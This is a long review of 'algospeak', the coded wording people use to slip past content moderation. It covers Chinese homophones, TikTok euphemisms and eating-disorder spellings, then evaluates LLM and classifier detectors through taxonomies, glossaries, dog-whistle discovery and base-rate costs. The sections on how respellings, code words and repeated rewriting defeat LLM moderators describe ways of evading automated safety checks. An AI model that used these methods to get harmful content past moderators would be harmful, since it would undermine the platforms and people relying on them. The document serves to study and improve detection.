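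In 2004 the Chinese Communist Party began promoting a "harmonious society". People came to associate the slogan with the suppression of criticism and started using "harmonise" (和谐, *héxié*) to mean "censor". They also replaced it with 河蟹 (*héxiè*, "river crab"), which sounds the same except for the last tone. Someone who doesn't know the pun reads the term literally, but it became so well known that the artist Ai Weiwei used *He Xie* as the title of a work.

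Once a harmless word becomes a popular reference to something sensitive, censors may block the word. Chinese censors blocked "Winnie the Pooh" in 2013 and 2017, after the bear became a mocking reference to President Xi Jinping. Some bans last only as long as a political event, so a word can become usable again.

A coded term is of little use until enough people know it, but the more people know it, the more likely moderators are to know it too. Models also learn popular codes, such as "spicy chicken" for "rubbish".

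Users can also move away from words altogether. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a self-compounding problem in videos that promote eating disorders. Platforms ban terms, users alter the spelling, and some then turn to images and sounds that only insiders can interpret. A text-only classifier would miss these signals. Bans may not weaken such groups. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) recounts a 2016 finding by Chancellor and colleagues that eating-disorder communities on Instagram grew stronger after adopting altered spellings.

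Some coded terms stay in use even after they become well known. In Yates's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun says that many replacements on TikTok are popular only briefly. However, "unalive", for "kill", is still common on TikTok and has spread to Twitter. Any moderator could recognise it by now, so people probably keep using it partly out of habit.

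A coded term can also gain a use beyond avoiding moderation. Some users wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian", and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it aloud as "le dollar bean". After a lesbian couple posted a video with the mispronunciation, other lesbian users adopted the phrase to describe themselves, so a filter that blocked it would now remove expressions of identity.

### A model of the trade-off

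Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, model the tension between hiding a message and getting it across. As a writer alters more of a message, a detector becomes less likely to catch it, but fewer readers understand it. An S-shaped curve describes the loss of understanding:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of alteration and U is the share of readers who recover the meaning. The parameter α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the value of d at which half of readers still understand. A second curve, D(d), gives the probability that the detector flags the message.

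Majority Understandable Modulation, or MUM, is the point past which most intended readers can no longer follow the message, although further changes would still help it avoid detection. For each message, the researchers define the smallest amount of alteration at which fewer than half of the readers understand. MUM is the average of these values over many messages. The model assumes that a writer who wants a large audience seeks the highest value of

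U(d) × (1 − D(d))

This multiplies the share of readers who understand the message by the chance that the detector misses it. According to the researchers, the product is usually highest just before the point where most readers stop understanding.

For the experiment, a researcher altered 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, in seven ways, including respelling, emoji, paraphrase and code words. The researcher applied each type of alteration at five levels, from about 10% to 50% of the words, producing 700 items (20 × 7 × 5). Seven LLMs then judged whether each item contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the altered words.

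OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini missed half of the statements once code words had replaced about 2.7 words. Its success rate at restoring the original words fell below half at 0.85 changed words, and was only 40% with one code word in the sentence.

Understanding collapsed well before detection did. If GPT-4o-mini stands in for both the reader and the detector, U × (1 − D), where U is the rate of understanding and D the rate of detection, stays below 0.04 at every level in the published curves for code words. An unexplained code word is a poor way to reach the public. The detector could still flag many of these statements without decoding the code word, probably because the rest of the sentence revealed the false claim.

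Changes in spelling or sound, such as "Kovit" for "Covid", had much less effect on either test. Overall, greater alteration significantly lowered detection in most combinations of model and method, and lowered understanding in about two thirds of them.

The thresholds are approximate. An appendix lists GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold for code words as 3.7 instead of 2.7. It also lists identical understanding thresholds, to four decimal places, for Mistral's and Alibaba's models on five of the seven methods, which looks like a copying error. For the other five models, the understanding threshold for code words is between 0.8 and 1.2, always below the detection threshold.

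A more basic problem is that the "readers" were LLMs. They had to restore the original wording almost exactly, so an answer that kept the meaning but used a different word would have failed. People did far better than models at restoring disguised Korean, so they could probably read more heavily altered text here too. The 20 statements were all in English and on one subject, and the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

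People keep evading moderation even when doing so loses them readers. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that leading LLM moderators missed an average of 80.3% of harmful posts that had been repeatedly rewritten.

### Does the limit hold for small groups?

MUM depends on who the readers are. Fillies and colleagues expect people with shared references to understand more heavily altered messages, which moves the curve to the right. They did not test this, but it follows from their formula. If every member of a group already knows the codes, U stays close to 1 however many words change, so the product is roughly the detector's miss rate and the limit nearly disappears.

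The model also assumes that the writer wants as many readers as possible. This is reasonable for someone spreading a rumour, but members of an extremist forum may only want to understand one another. Similarly, someone using a dog whistle does not need most listeners to notice the second message.

Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, found that whether readers recognise coded language depends on the kind of code as well as the group they belong to. They analysed 13,780 posts with high evasion scores from 721,236 Reddit discussions about climate. General readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but only experts could recognise misused scientific jargon, and the estimated harm of the jargon was 16.5% lower for experts. The harm estimates came from an LLM that agreed substantially with experts (a kappa of 0.73), but they do not directly measure how readers react.

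Small groups that use a secret code have to teach it to newcomers. A moderator can also learn the code from the posts that teach newcomers, as Llama 3.3 did from example posts from the incel forum. A private group that never explains its terms in writing would be harder to learn from.

### Captions altered for a filter that may not exist

Captions can avoid the trade-off because viewers also hear the words. Zhao studied 200,913 Chinese movie-recap videos, in which a narrator retells a film's plot, from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they generally had larger audiences. The narration was unaltered, but some captions replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, 精灵 (*jīnglíng*, "elf") became 精L. A platform that transcribed the audio could also recover the original words.

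To find the alterations, Zhao fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20 examples, had it suggest altered terms and their originals, and checked its suggestions by hand. The resulting dictionary has 2,067 terms. Zhao found that 79.83% of the channels altered at least one caption, but only 15.14% of the videos contained an alteration. These figures are lower bounds because the count left out emoji, substitute words and skipped words.

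Creators left most sensitive words unaltered. Words about killing had the highest alteration rate, at 5.5%. Words about death came next in number of alterations, followed by superlatives and ranking words such as "most" and "first".

Zhao then tested whether commercial filters would have flagged the original words. Chinese creators use two services, Cizhua and Check51, to check text for risky wording before posting. Zhao restored the altered words in a 5% sample of the captions and ran the text through both. At least one service flagged 61 of the 171 restored words (35.7%). The services also raised 947 and 3,116 flags on wording that creators had left alone, so creators were evidently not just following these tools.

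This does not show that Douyin would have allowed the other 110 words. Cizhua and Check51 are independent of the platform, and Zhao notes that such services may exaggerate risks to seem useful. Zhao did not test Douyin's moderation directly by posting matching videos with plain and altered captions and comparing what happened to them. The study still helps separate three situations.

Some restrictions are real. China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin enforces this on merchants.

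Creators apply some real restrictions to uses they don't cover. A narrator has no legal reason to disguise "first" when describing a film plot, and according to Cizhua's own explanation, "first day" is not a superlative. Yet "first", "second" and "last" are among the twenty words that creators altered most often.

Other restrictions may be imaginary. Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, said it was a rumour that people need to write 米 (*mǐ*, "rice") for "money". Douyin has also said that it allows many commonly altered words and can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. Outsiders cannot verify these statements. Creators see other people penalised and their own audiences drop without explanation, so their doubts are understandable even where the rumour is false. Zhao calls this a trust gap and argues that beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the moderation itself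 does.

In sponsored videos, creators respond to a real rule. In the 498 videos with an advertisement built into the recap, they altered 3.0% of superlatives and ranking words, compared with 2.2% in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. But they altered police-related words less often (1.3% against 3.3%), and their overall alteration rate was also lower. Zhao has no explanation for the decrease. Sponsors may prefer readable captions, but that is a guess.

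The dictionary contains few politically sensitive terms. Zhao suspects that creators avoid such subjects entirely, which is the strongest form of self-censorship and one that a count of altered words misses. The evidence is also limited to one genre and to creators who reposted their work abroad. These creators usually upload the same video everywhere, so YouTube viewers may see captions altered to suit a stricter platform.

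A classifier trained to treat odd spellings as suspicious would flag many of these harmless film summaries. But when creators alter a word in harmless videos, the platform has more examples to learn from, so altering that word hides a threat less well.

### Why creators do it

In interviews cited by Zhao, TikTok creators also gave evading moderation as their main reason for using coded terms. They found moderation inconsistent and biased, and wanted their videos to reach people. The interviews were with 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada in the summer of 2022.

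Several creators said their videos had been wrongly flagged. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok removed a video for harassment because the text contained the word "harassment". A sex educator lost a video with an anatomical diagram while more explicit material stayed up. Most had learned what to avoid by trial and error, by reading the rules or by copying other creators. But one who discussed abortion openly was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the word.

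These interviews are good evidence of what creators believe, but they don't show how often the beliefs are right. The interviewers found participants by searching for algospeak, so they didn't hear from people who had decided it was unnecessary.

In the conversation with Yates, Calhoun adds that the people who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalised groups, including Black, transgender and queer creators. She considers the effect on them disproportionate, although TikTok publishes no statistics that could confirm this. She also points out that people use these forms to show that they belong to a group or share a political view, a motive that better moderation would not remove.

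The same techniques serve different purposes. Sound-alike words hide an insult in the RedNote comment about a building, a medical term in "sir-come-sized" (circumcised), and a complaint about censorship in "river crab". Emoji can carry racist abuse, as in the Brazilian post about footballers, or help people report harassment, as with "rice bunny".

### China's campaigns against wordplay

Chinese authorities have repeatedly tried to restrict wordplay as well as particular words. Language Log's *Punning banned in China* reports that the country's broadcasting regulator issued an order against puns in 2014. In July 2022 Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and "misspelled" words, according to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*. Weibo said it wanted a healthier online environment and less misinformation.

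The broadest campaign began in October 2024, when China's education ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, announced action against non-standard language. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the notice, which covers distortions of the sound, form or meaning of words, invented slang and "obscure expressions", especially on home pages and trending lists. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* reports that homophones were among the targets.

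The official reason was to protect children. An editorial in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, warned that jargon and memes could erode minors' values (quoted in Taipei Times, 2024). The Taipei Times report describes puns and homophones as one of the last safe ways to discuss sensitive subjects. Both concerns can apply to the same rule, because "obscure expressions" could cover either a sexual code word under a child's video or a joke about the president.

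Many Weibo users blamed the censors. China Digital Times, a website that archives censored material, translated some of their comments, including "There are too many 'sensitive words,' so we use homophones instead." Others asked the platforms to publish their lists of blocked words. Within days, many comments under the post had disappeared.

Newer campaigns are more specific. In June 2026 the regulator began three months of action on account names and profiles. According to Science and Technology Daily's *中央网信办开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动* (2026), its notice explicitly lists homophones, veiled words and emoji used to mock or insult others. A four-month campaign to protect minors followed in July. Xinhua's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动* (2026) lists sexually suggestive images and slang under videos of children, and code words for selling e-cigarettes. Many platforms outside China would also want to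 catch this content.

Regulators also expect moderation software to keep up. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that during a separate campaign against the misuse of AI, authorities in Beijing told platforms to improve their review systems to better detect new variants of banned material. The campaign removed more than 5.61 million items nationwide, but that total includes faked videos, impersonation and vulgar content. The regulator gave no separate figure for coded wording and did not say how many harmless posts the upgraded systems removed.

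## What improves detection, and at what cost

How a platform can catch new coded wording depends on what information its moderators lack. Adding pinyin to a prompt gives a model the sound of a Chinese comment, and training a classifier on every script gives it the spellings users type. Other methods provide descriptions of how people hide words, the meanings of particular terms, or examples of how a community writes. Several of these methods also produce more false flags, which matters a great deal when coded posts are rare.

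### Describing the disguises in the prompt

The prompt for an LLM moderator usually describes what a platform forbids but not how people disguise it. Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether describing the disguises helps. Their taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. One sub-class covers rules that turn letters into numbers, as when 1312 stands for the anti-police slogan ACAB.

They collected 1,400 TikTok captions from spring 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from the preceding autumn and winter, all in English. They deliberately included many posts with words that often serve as codes, and two annotators found coded language in 44.8% of all the posts. Three LLMs judged every post with each of six prompts. One prompt had no taxonomy, four had older taxonomies by other researchers, and one had the new taxonomy. All six contained the same four worked examples.

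The last two columns of the table show how well each model marked the exact coded expressions, first without a taxonomy and then with the new one.

| Model | Accuracy, no taxonomy | Accuracy, worst older taxonomy | Accuracy, new taxonomy | Recall on expressions | Precision on expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.843 | 0.483 → 0.623 | 0.791 → 0.707 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.832 | 0.618 → 0.660 | 0.746 → 0.720 |
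| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.798 | 0.777 | 0.828 | 0.534 → 0.589 | 0.683 → 0.713 |

The new taxonomy raised accuracy for all three models, but Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate without a taxonomy, gained only one point. Two of the older taxonomies lowered accuracy for every model. The worst came from a 2014 study of the nicknames that Chinese users invent for people and organisations, so it left out most of what English speakers do on TikTok. A model may treat an incomplete list as complete and miss any disguise not on it.

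GPT-5.4's gain came mostly from Bluesky, where its accuracy rose from 0.753 to 0.880. On TikTok it rose from 0.799 to 0.827, and the best older taxonomy had already reached 0.823.

The researchers also deleted one class at a time from GPT-5.4's prompt. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points each time, and they conclude that every class contributes useful guidance. That can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the class for translation and transliteration lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or 48 posts, but only ten posts in the test contain such a disguise. The full list may make the model more likely to flag anything unusual, or some of the drop may be random variation between runs.

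A taxonomy does seem to help with expressions that combine several tricks. Of the 257 in the test, GPT-5.4 found 147 with the new taxonomy and 101 without any.

To test another language, Firoozfar and colleagues ran the same prompts on 800 Chinese-language restaurant reviews from Wan and colleagues' dataset, 392 of them coded. The new taxonomy again worked best for all three models. Accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.700 for GPT-5.4, from 0.719 to 0.807 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.549 to 0.629 for DeepSeek V4. Calling every review uncoded would give an accuracy of 0.51. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 caught 42% of the coded reviews and DeepSeek V4 only 26%. Sonnet 4.6 caught 79%, but it wrongly flagged 17% of the uncoded ones, up from 10%.

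The low catch rates may be due more to the instructions than to Chinese. The English prompt limited coded language to expressions whose hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. Wan and colleagues' annotators marked a respelling of "super" as coded, though it hardly fits that definition. The researchers' own prompt used a broader definition, and an older DeepSeek model did much better with it on the same collection.

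Firoozfar and colleagues warn against using this kind of detection for automatic enforcement, because a hidden meaning need not break any rule. A model may learn from a taxonomy that ordinary words can acquire secret senses, but not what a particular word means to a particular group.

In an earlier experiment, Fillies and Paschke (2024, *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*) asked GPT-4 to decode 69 terms that TikTok creators had used. It decoded 79.4% of them on its first try, when it mistook "le dollar bean" for the Lebanese pound, for example, and 98.5% after the researchers added an example sentence for each term it had missed. The test was easier than real moderation because each prompt presented the term as standing for something else and hinted at the kind of change, such as phonetic resemblance, information that a moderator reading a stream of posts doesn't have.

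### Training a classifier on code types

Instead of relying on the prompt, a platform can train a classifier on what an LLM computes while reading a post. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on implicit hate speech, using six code types: irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation and idiom. People find these hard to tell apart. Three annotators who sorted 200 Chinese posts into a longer version of the list agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.43).

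In the prompting test, an LLM read a description of the code types and then judged whether a post was implicit hate or neutral. In the training test, the LLM read the same material, but the researchers ignored its answer and trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict the label from the numbers its internal layers produced. They did not change the LLM itself.

They tried 21 versions of the second method, varying what the description contained and how they combined it with the post. The table gives F1 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adapted to Chinese, on one Chinese and two English collections.

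| Collection | Prompt, no code types | Best prompt with code types | Classifier, no code types | Classifier with code types, average of 21 | Classifier with code types, best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| Latent-hatred (English) | 0.333 | 0.432 | 0.628 | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| ISHate (English) | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.706 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on labelled posts. Code types add one to three points on average. The best-of-21 column overstates their value because the best of many attempts is partly due to luck. For Baichuan 2, another Chinese-English model from 2023, putting all six code types into one input lowered F1 in every trial on all three collections. These models are old, and a current LLM would need less help.

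Descriptions of codes also caused false flags. The classifier labeled one harmless Chinese comment, a common abbreviation for "LOL" and a remark about someone's signature, as implicit hate. Wei and colleagues attribute such mistakes to overcorrection, in which a model given more information about code types more often mistakes harmless abbreviations or slang for signs of hatred. A platform that trained a classifier this way would need plenty of harmless slang in its training posts.

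### Supplying the meaning of a term

A glossary supplies the conventions that a taxonomy leaves out. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built glossaries of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries for English, 1,644 for French and 288 for Greek. Each entry describes a term's harmless meanings as well as its offensive ones. For example, the Greek word for "sister" can also mean "nun" or be an insult to gay men.

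Their system checks each text in two ways. A program looks for glossary terms, and if it finds any, an LLM reads the entry and decides whether the text uses the offensive sense. Separately, an LLM without the glossary looks for attacks on a group. The system flags the text if either check does.

The researchers tested it on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three people from organisations that work on hate speech and online safety. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

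| Language and model | LLM without glossary | Glossary check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.90 |
| English, Llama-based 8B | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.96 / 0.91 / 0.93 |
| French, Llama-based 8B | 0.93 / 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.73 / 0.81 |
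| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.30 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Greek, Llama-based 8B | 0.85 / 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.84 |

The glossary raised recall in every row, by four to twenty points, and usually lowered precision by about one to three points. The small English model lost as much precision as it gained in recall. Used alone, the glossary check missed about two thirds of the hateful tweets, because most of them contained no listed term that the LLM judged offensive.

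The precision figures depend on how borderline tweets are counted. Counting them as harmless lowered precision for Claude's combined system in English from 0.92 to 0.47.

The tweets were ordinary hate speech, with no special selection of coded posts. Liartis and colleagues argue that the glossary matters most for rare and new terms, which seems plausible, but they did not test it. The program matches dictionary forms of words, so it would also miss most homophones and any respelling without its own entry.

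Building a glossary takes more work than the number of entries suggests. Two legal experts checked all the Greek entries but only a 10% sample of the English and French ones, which Claude had filtered and described. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, were far stricter. They wanted English words like "snowflake" that have become insults and kept their ordinary sense, and they started from 21,263 entries in nine existing lists:

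- Removing very short words, plurals and words without a structured Wiktionary entry left 6,696.
- Requiring both a neutral and an offensive sense, and a moderate number of appearances in old newspapers and modern posts, left 2,503.
- Asking a small LLM to judge the definitions left 522.
- A further LLM stage and manual checks left 19.

In the third step, the researchers hid the word and showed only its definitions, because LLMs tend to assume that a word that is offensive today was always offensive. English has more than 19 such words. A term had to appear in newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, which excluded recently coined words.

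A finished glossary also goes out of date, as happened with *tugeges* on Meta's slur list. Classifiers have the same problem. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10 to 15% of their macro F1 on posts written long after their training data.

### Searching the web and writing rules

Web search can reduce the delay. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) describes SeTox, a system that lets an LLM look up new Chinese terms online before it judges whether a text is toxic. The researchers report that this works well. However, SeTox runs only one search per text, which may not be enough when the explanation of one term contains another unfamiliar term. It also ignores images and video. Search would help little with slang that a small group never explains in public.

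Platforms can also write down what their moderators have learned. In *ChineseHarm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), annotators read violations from a large Chinese platform and wrote a new rule whenever a text fitted none of the existing ones. The benchmark has 6,000 texts in six categories, including gambling, fraud and harmless text. Adding the rules to the prompt raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.71 to 0.78 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.73 to 0.80.

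Small models could not use the rules this way. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score rose only from 0.41 to 0.46. It did much better after training on 3,000 examples per category written by GPT-4o, which imitated different kinds of author and common evasion tactics. The trained model scored 0.57 when GPT-4o wrote the examples without the rules and 0.77, close to GPT-4o's own score, when GPT-4o had the rules. A version with 3 billion parameters did equally well. Leaving the evasion tactics out of the examples lowered scores.

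These gains would probably be smaller on new posts. The annotators wrote the rules while reading the pool of texts from which the test came, so every harmful text in the test fits a rule, but a new type of gambling advertisement may not. The harmless texts come from a collection of answers to instructions rather than from the platform, so real conversations about money or card games would probably lead to more false flags.

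Older classifiers can be adapted with fewer resources. In *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) added abusive slang and variant spellings to BERT's vocabulary so that the tokeniser no longer breaks them into fragments. The classifier still has to learn what each new token means from labelled posts that contain it. They also trained on only the most informative 75% of their examples. They reported competitive results for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much the new vocabulary contributed.

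### Finding codes that nobody has listed

Glossaries and word lists need to be updated with new terms. *Making FETCH! Happen* tests how well systems find them. Each system receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. The known dog whistles come mostly from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary.

The researchers used three collections. The easiest has about 16,000 Reddit posts, each containing a dog whistle. The next has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right. The last has 7 million tweets, 1 million of which contain a listed term. They call the last one realistic, although listed terms appear in one of every seven tweets, far more often than a moderator would normally see them.

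Older methods look for words that occur in similar surroundings to the known ones. The researchers built a system of their own, EarShot, which works in three steps:

1. A small language model turns every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, the system finds the most similar other post.
3. It extracts candidate terms from these similar posts. In the direct version, an LLM lists the dog whistles it sees. In the filtered version, a model first discards posts that look harmless, and a keyword program picks terms from the remainder.

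The table gives the best result for each method, as precision and then recall, in percent.

| Collection | Word similarity | EarShot, direct | EarShot, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.5 / 8.4 | 20.3 / 56.3 | 14.9 / 13.5 |
| Gab | 1.6 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 13.6 | 14.8 / 1.7 |
| Twitter | 3.0 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 60.3 | 10.0 / 1.5 |

On Twitter, the direct version found most of the missing terms but made more than a hundred suggestions for each correct one. One in ten of the filtered version's suggestions was correct, but it found almost none of the missing terms. A moderation team could perhaps work with a list that is 10% correct, but not if it contains only a couple of real terms.

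The filter often removes the harmless-looking posts in which dog whistles tend to appear. On Gab, it left mostly overt slurs, while the simple word-similarity method found subtler terms.

EarShot never found a dog whistle written as an emoji. It missed phrases with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and it was worse at finding recent terms than old ones. The weakness on recent terms is serious because the method is meant to find new codes. It also suggests that the LLM was partly recalling terms from its training data, which may have included the glossary.

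Precision may be somewhat better than the table suggests, since real codes missing from the glossary count as mistakes. The LLMs were small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger current ones would probably judge candidates better. Someone would still have to check the candidates, as the researchers recommend.

### Small classifiers trained on local posts

A classifier can learn a community's vocabulary from examples, without a glossary. LionGuard 2, which the Singapore government uses in its own services, is one such classifier. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025, *LIONGUARD 2*) sent each text to a commercial OpenAI model that returns 3,072 numbers representing the text's meaning. They trained a very small network, with 0.85 million parameters, to turn these numbers into a safe-or-unsafe decision and scores for six kinds of harm.

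The training set has 26,207 texts, most of them comments from Singaporean forums. The researchers had three LLMs label the texts, choosing the ones that agreed best with six human annotators. Training the small network takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Giving Llama Guard 3 extra training on Singlish took 16 hours on a powerful graphics chip. The retrained Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.90 on the Singlish texts in RabakBench, against 0.86 for the small network.

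The finished LionGuard 2 scored 0.88 on those texts, and no commercial or open rival Tan and colleagues tested scored above 0.70. On the Tamil version it scored 0.67, below Google's service and Llama Guard 4. Two tables in the paper swap its scores for Chinese and Malay, 0.88 and 0.78. Comparison with the rivals' earlier results suggests that 0.88 is the Chinese score.

However, flagging every RabakBench text would score almost as well (0.87), so the researchers' own test set is better evidence. It contains about 13,300 texts, and they split the data by time, so the test resembles later use. LionGuard 2 scored 0.77 on this set, and the best rival scored 0.57. LLMs also labelled these texts, so part of the classifier's score may come from repeating the labellers' mistakes.

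Training on local data improved detection most. The same network scored an average F1 of 0.80 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 0.45 when trained only on public English datasets, and 0.82 when trained on both. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini translate local comments into Malay and Tamil to get more training data, but this lowered scores, so they left the translations out. They suspect the LLM lost some of the toxicity or misunderstood the context.

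LionGuard 2 was also robust to random misspellings and changes in punctuation and case. Its F1 fell by 1.5 points, compared with almost 12 for OpenAI's moderation service. Random typing errors are easier to handle than deliberate puns, though, so this result is weak evidence of how well it detects wordplay.

For coded language, the main advantage is that retraining is cheap, so a platform could add new comments every week, though it would still have to find and label them. The platform would also depend on OpenAI, because any change to the model that produces the 3,072 numbers could require retraining.

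### When coded posts are rare

Most of these tests contain a far higher share of coded or harmful posts than a platform would normally see. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found that about 0.35% were coded. At that rate, 35 of every 10,000 posts would be coded. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5% would catch 28 of them and wrongly flag about 500 other posts.

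| | Coded | Not coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 35 | 9,965 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 28 | 498 | 526 |

Only about 5% of the flags are right (28 ÷ 526). If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post, finding the 28 coded posts takes more than four hours, and the reviewer must then decide whether any of them breaks a rule. For half of the flags to be right, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.28%.

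By the same arithmetic, prompts that describe disguises can lower overall accuracy when coded posts are rare. In Firoozfar and colleagues' English test, the new taxonomy raised the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 caught from 60% to 77%, and its false-flag rate from 6.7% to 10%. At those rates, if 35 of 10,000 posts were coded, the model would catch about six more of them and wrongly flag about 330 more uncoded posts. Overall accuracy, which rose by almost six points in the test, would fall by about three. The real increase in false flags would probably be smaller, because many of the uncoded posts in the test contained suspicious words and most ordinary posts do not.

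A platform can reduce the waste by using such a detector where codes are common. On a forum where 10% of posts were coded, the illustrative detector would flag 1,250 of 10,000 posts, and 800 of those flags (64%) would be correct. The platform could also run a detector that needs little compute on every post and send only the flagged ones to a stronger LLM with a glossary. This second check would save reviewers' time but could not recover the seven coded posts that the first detector missed.
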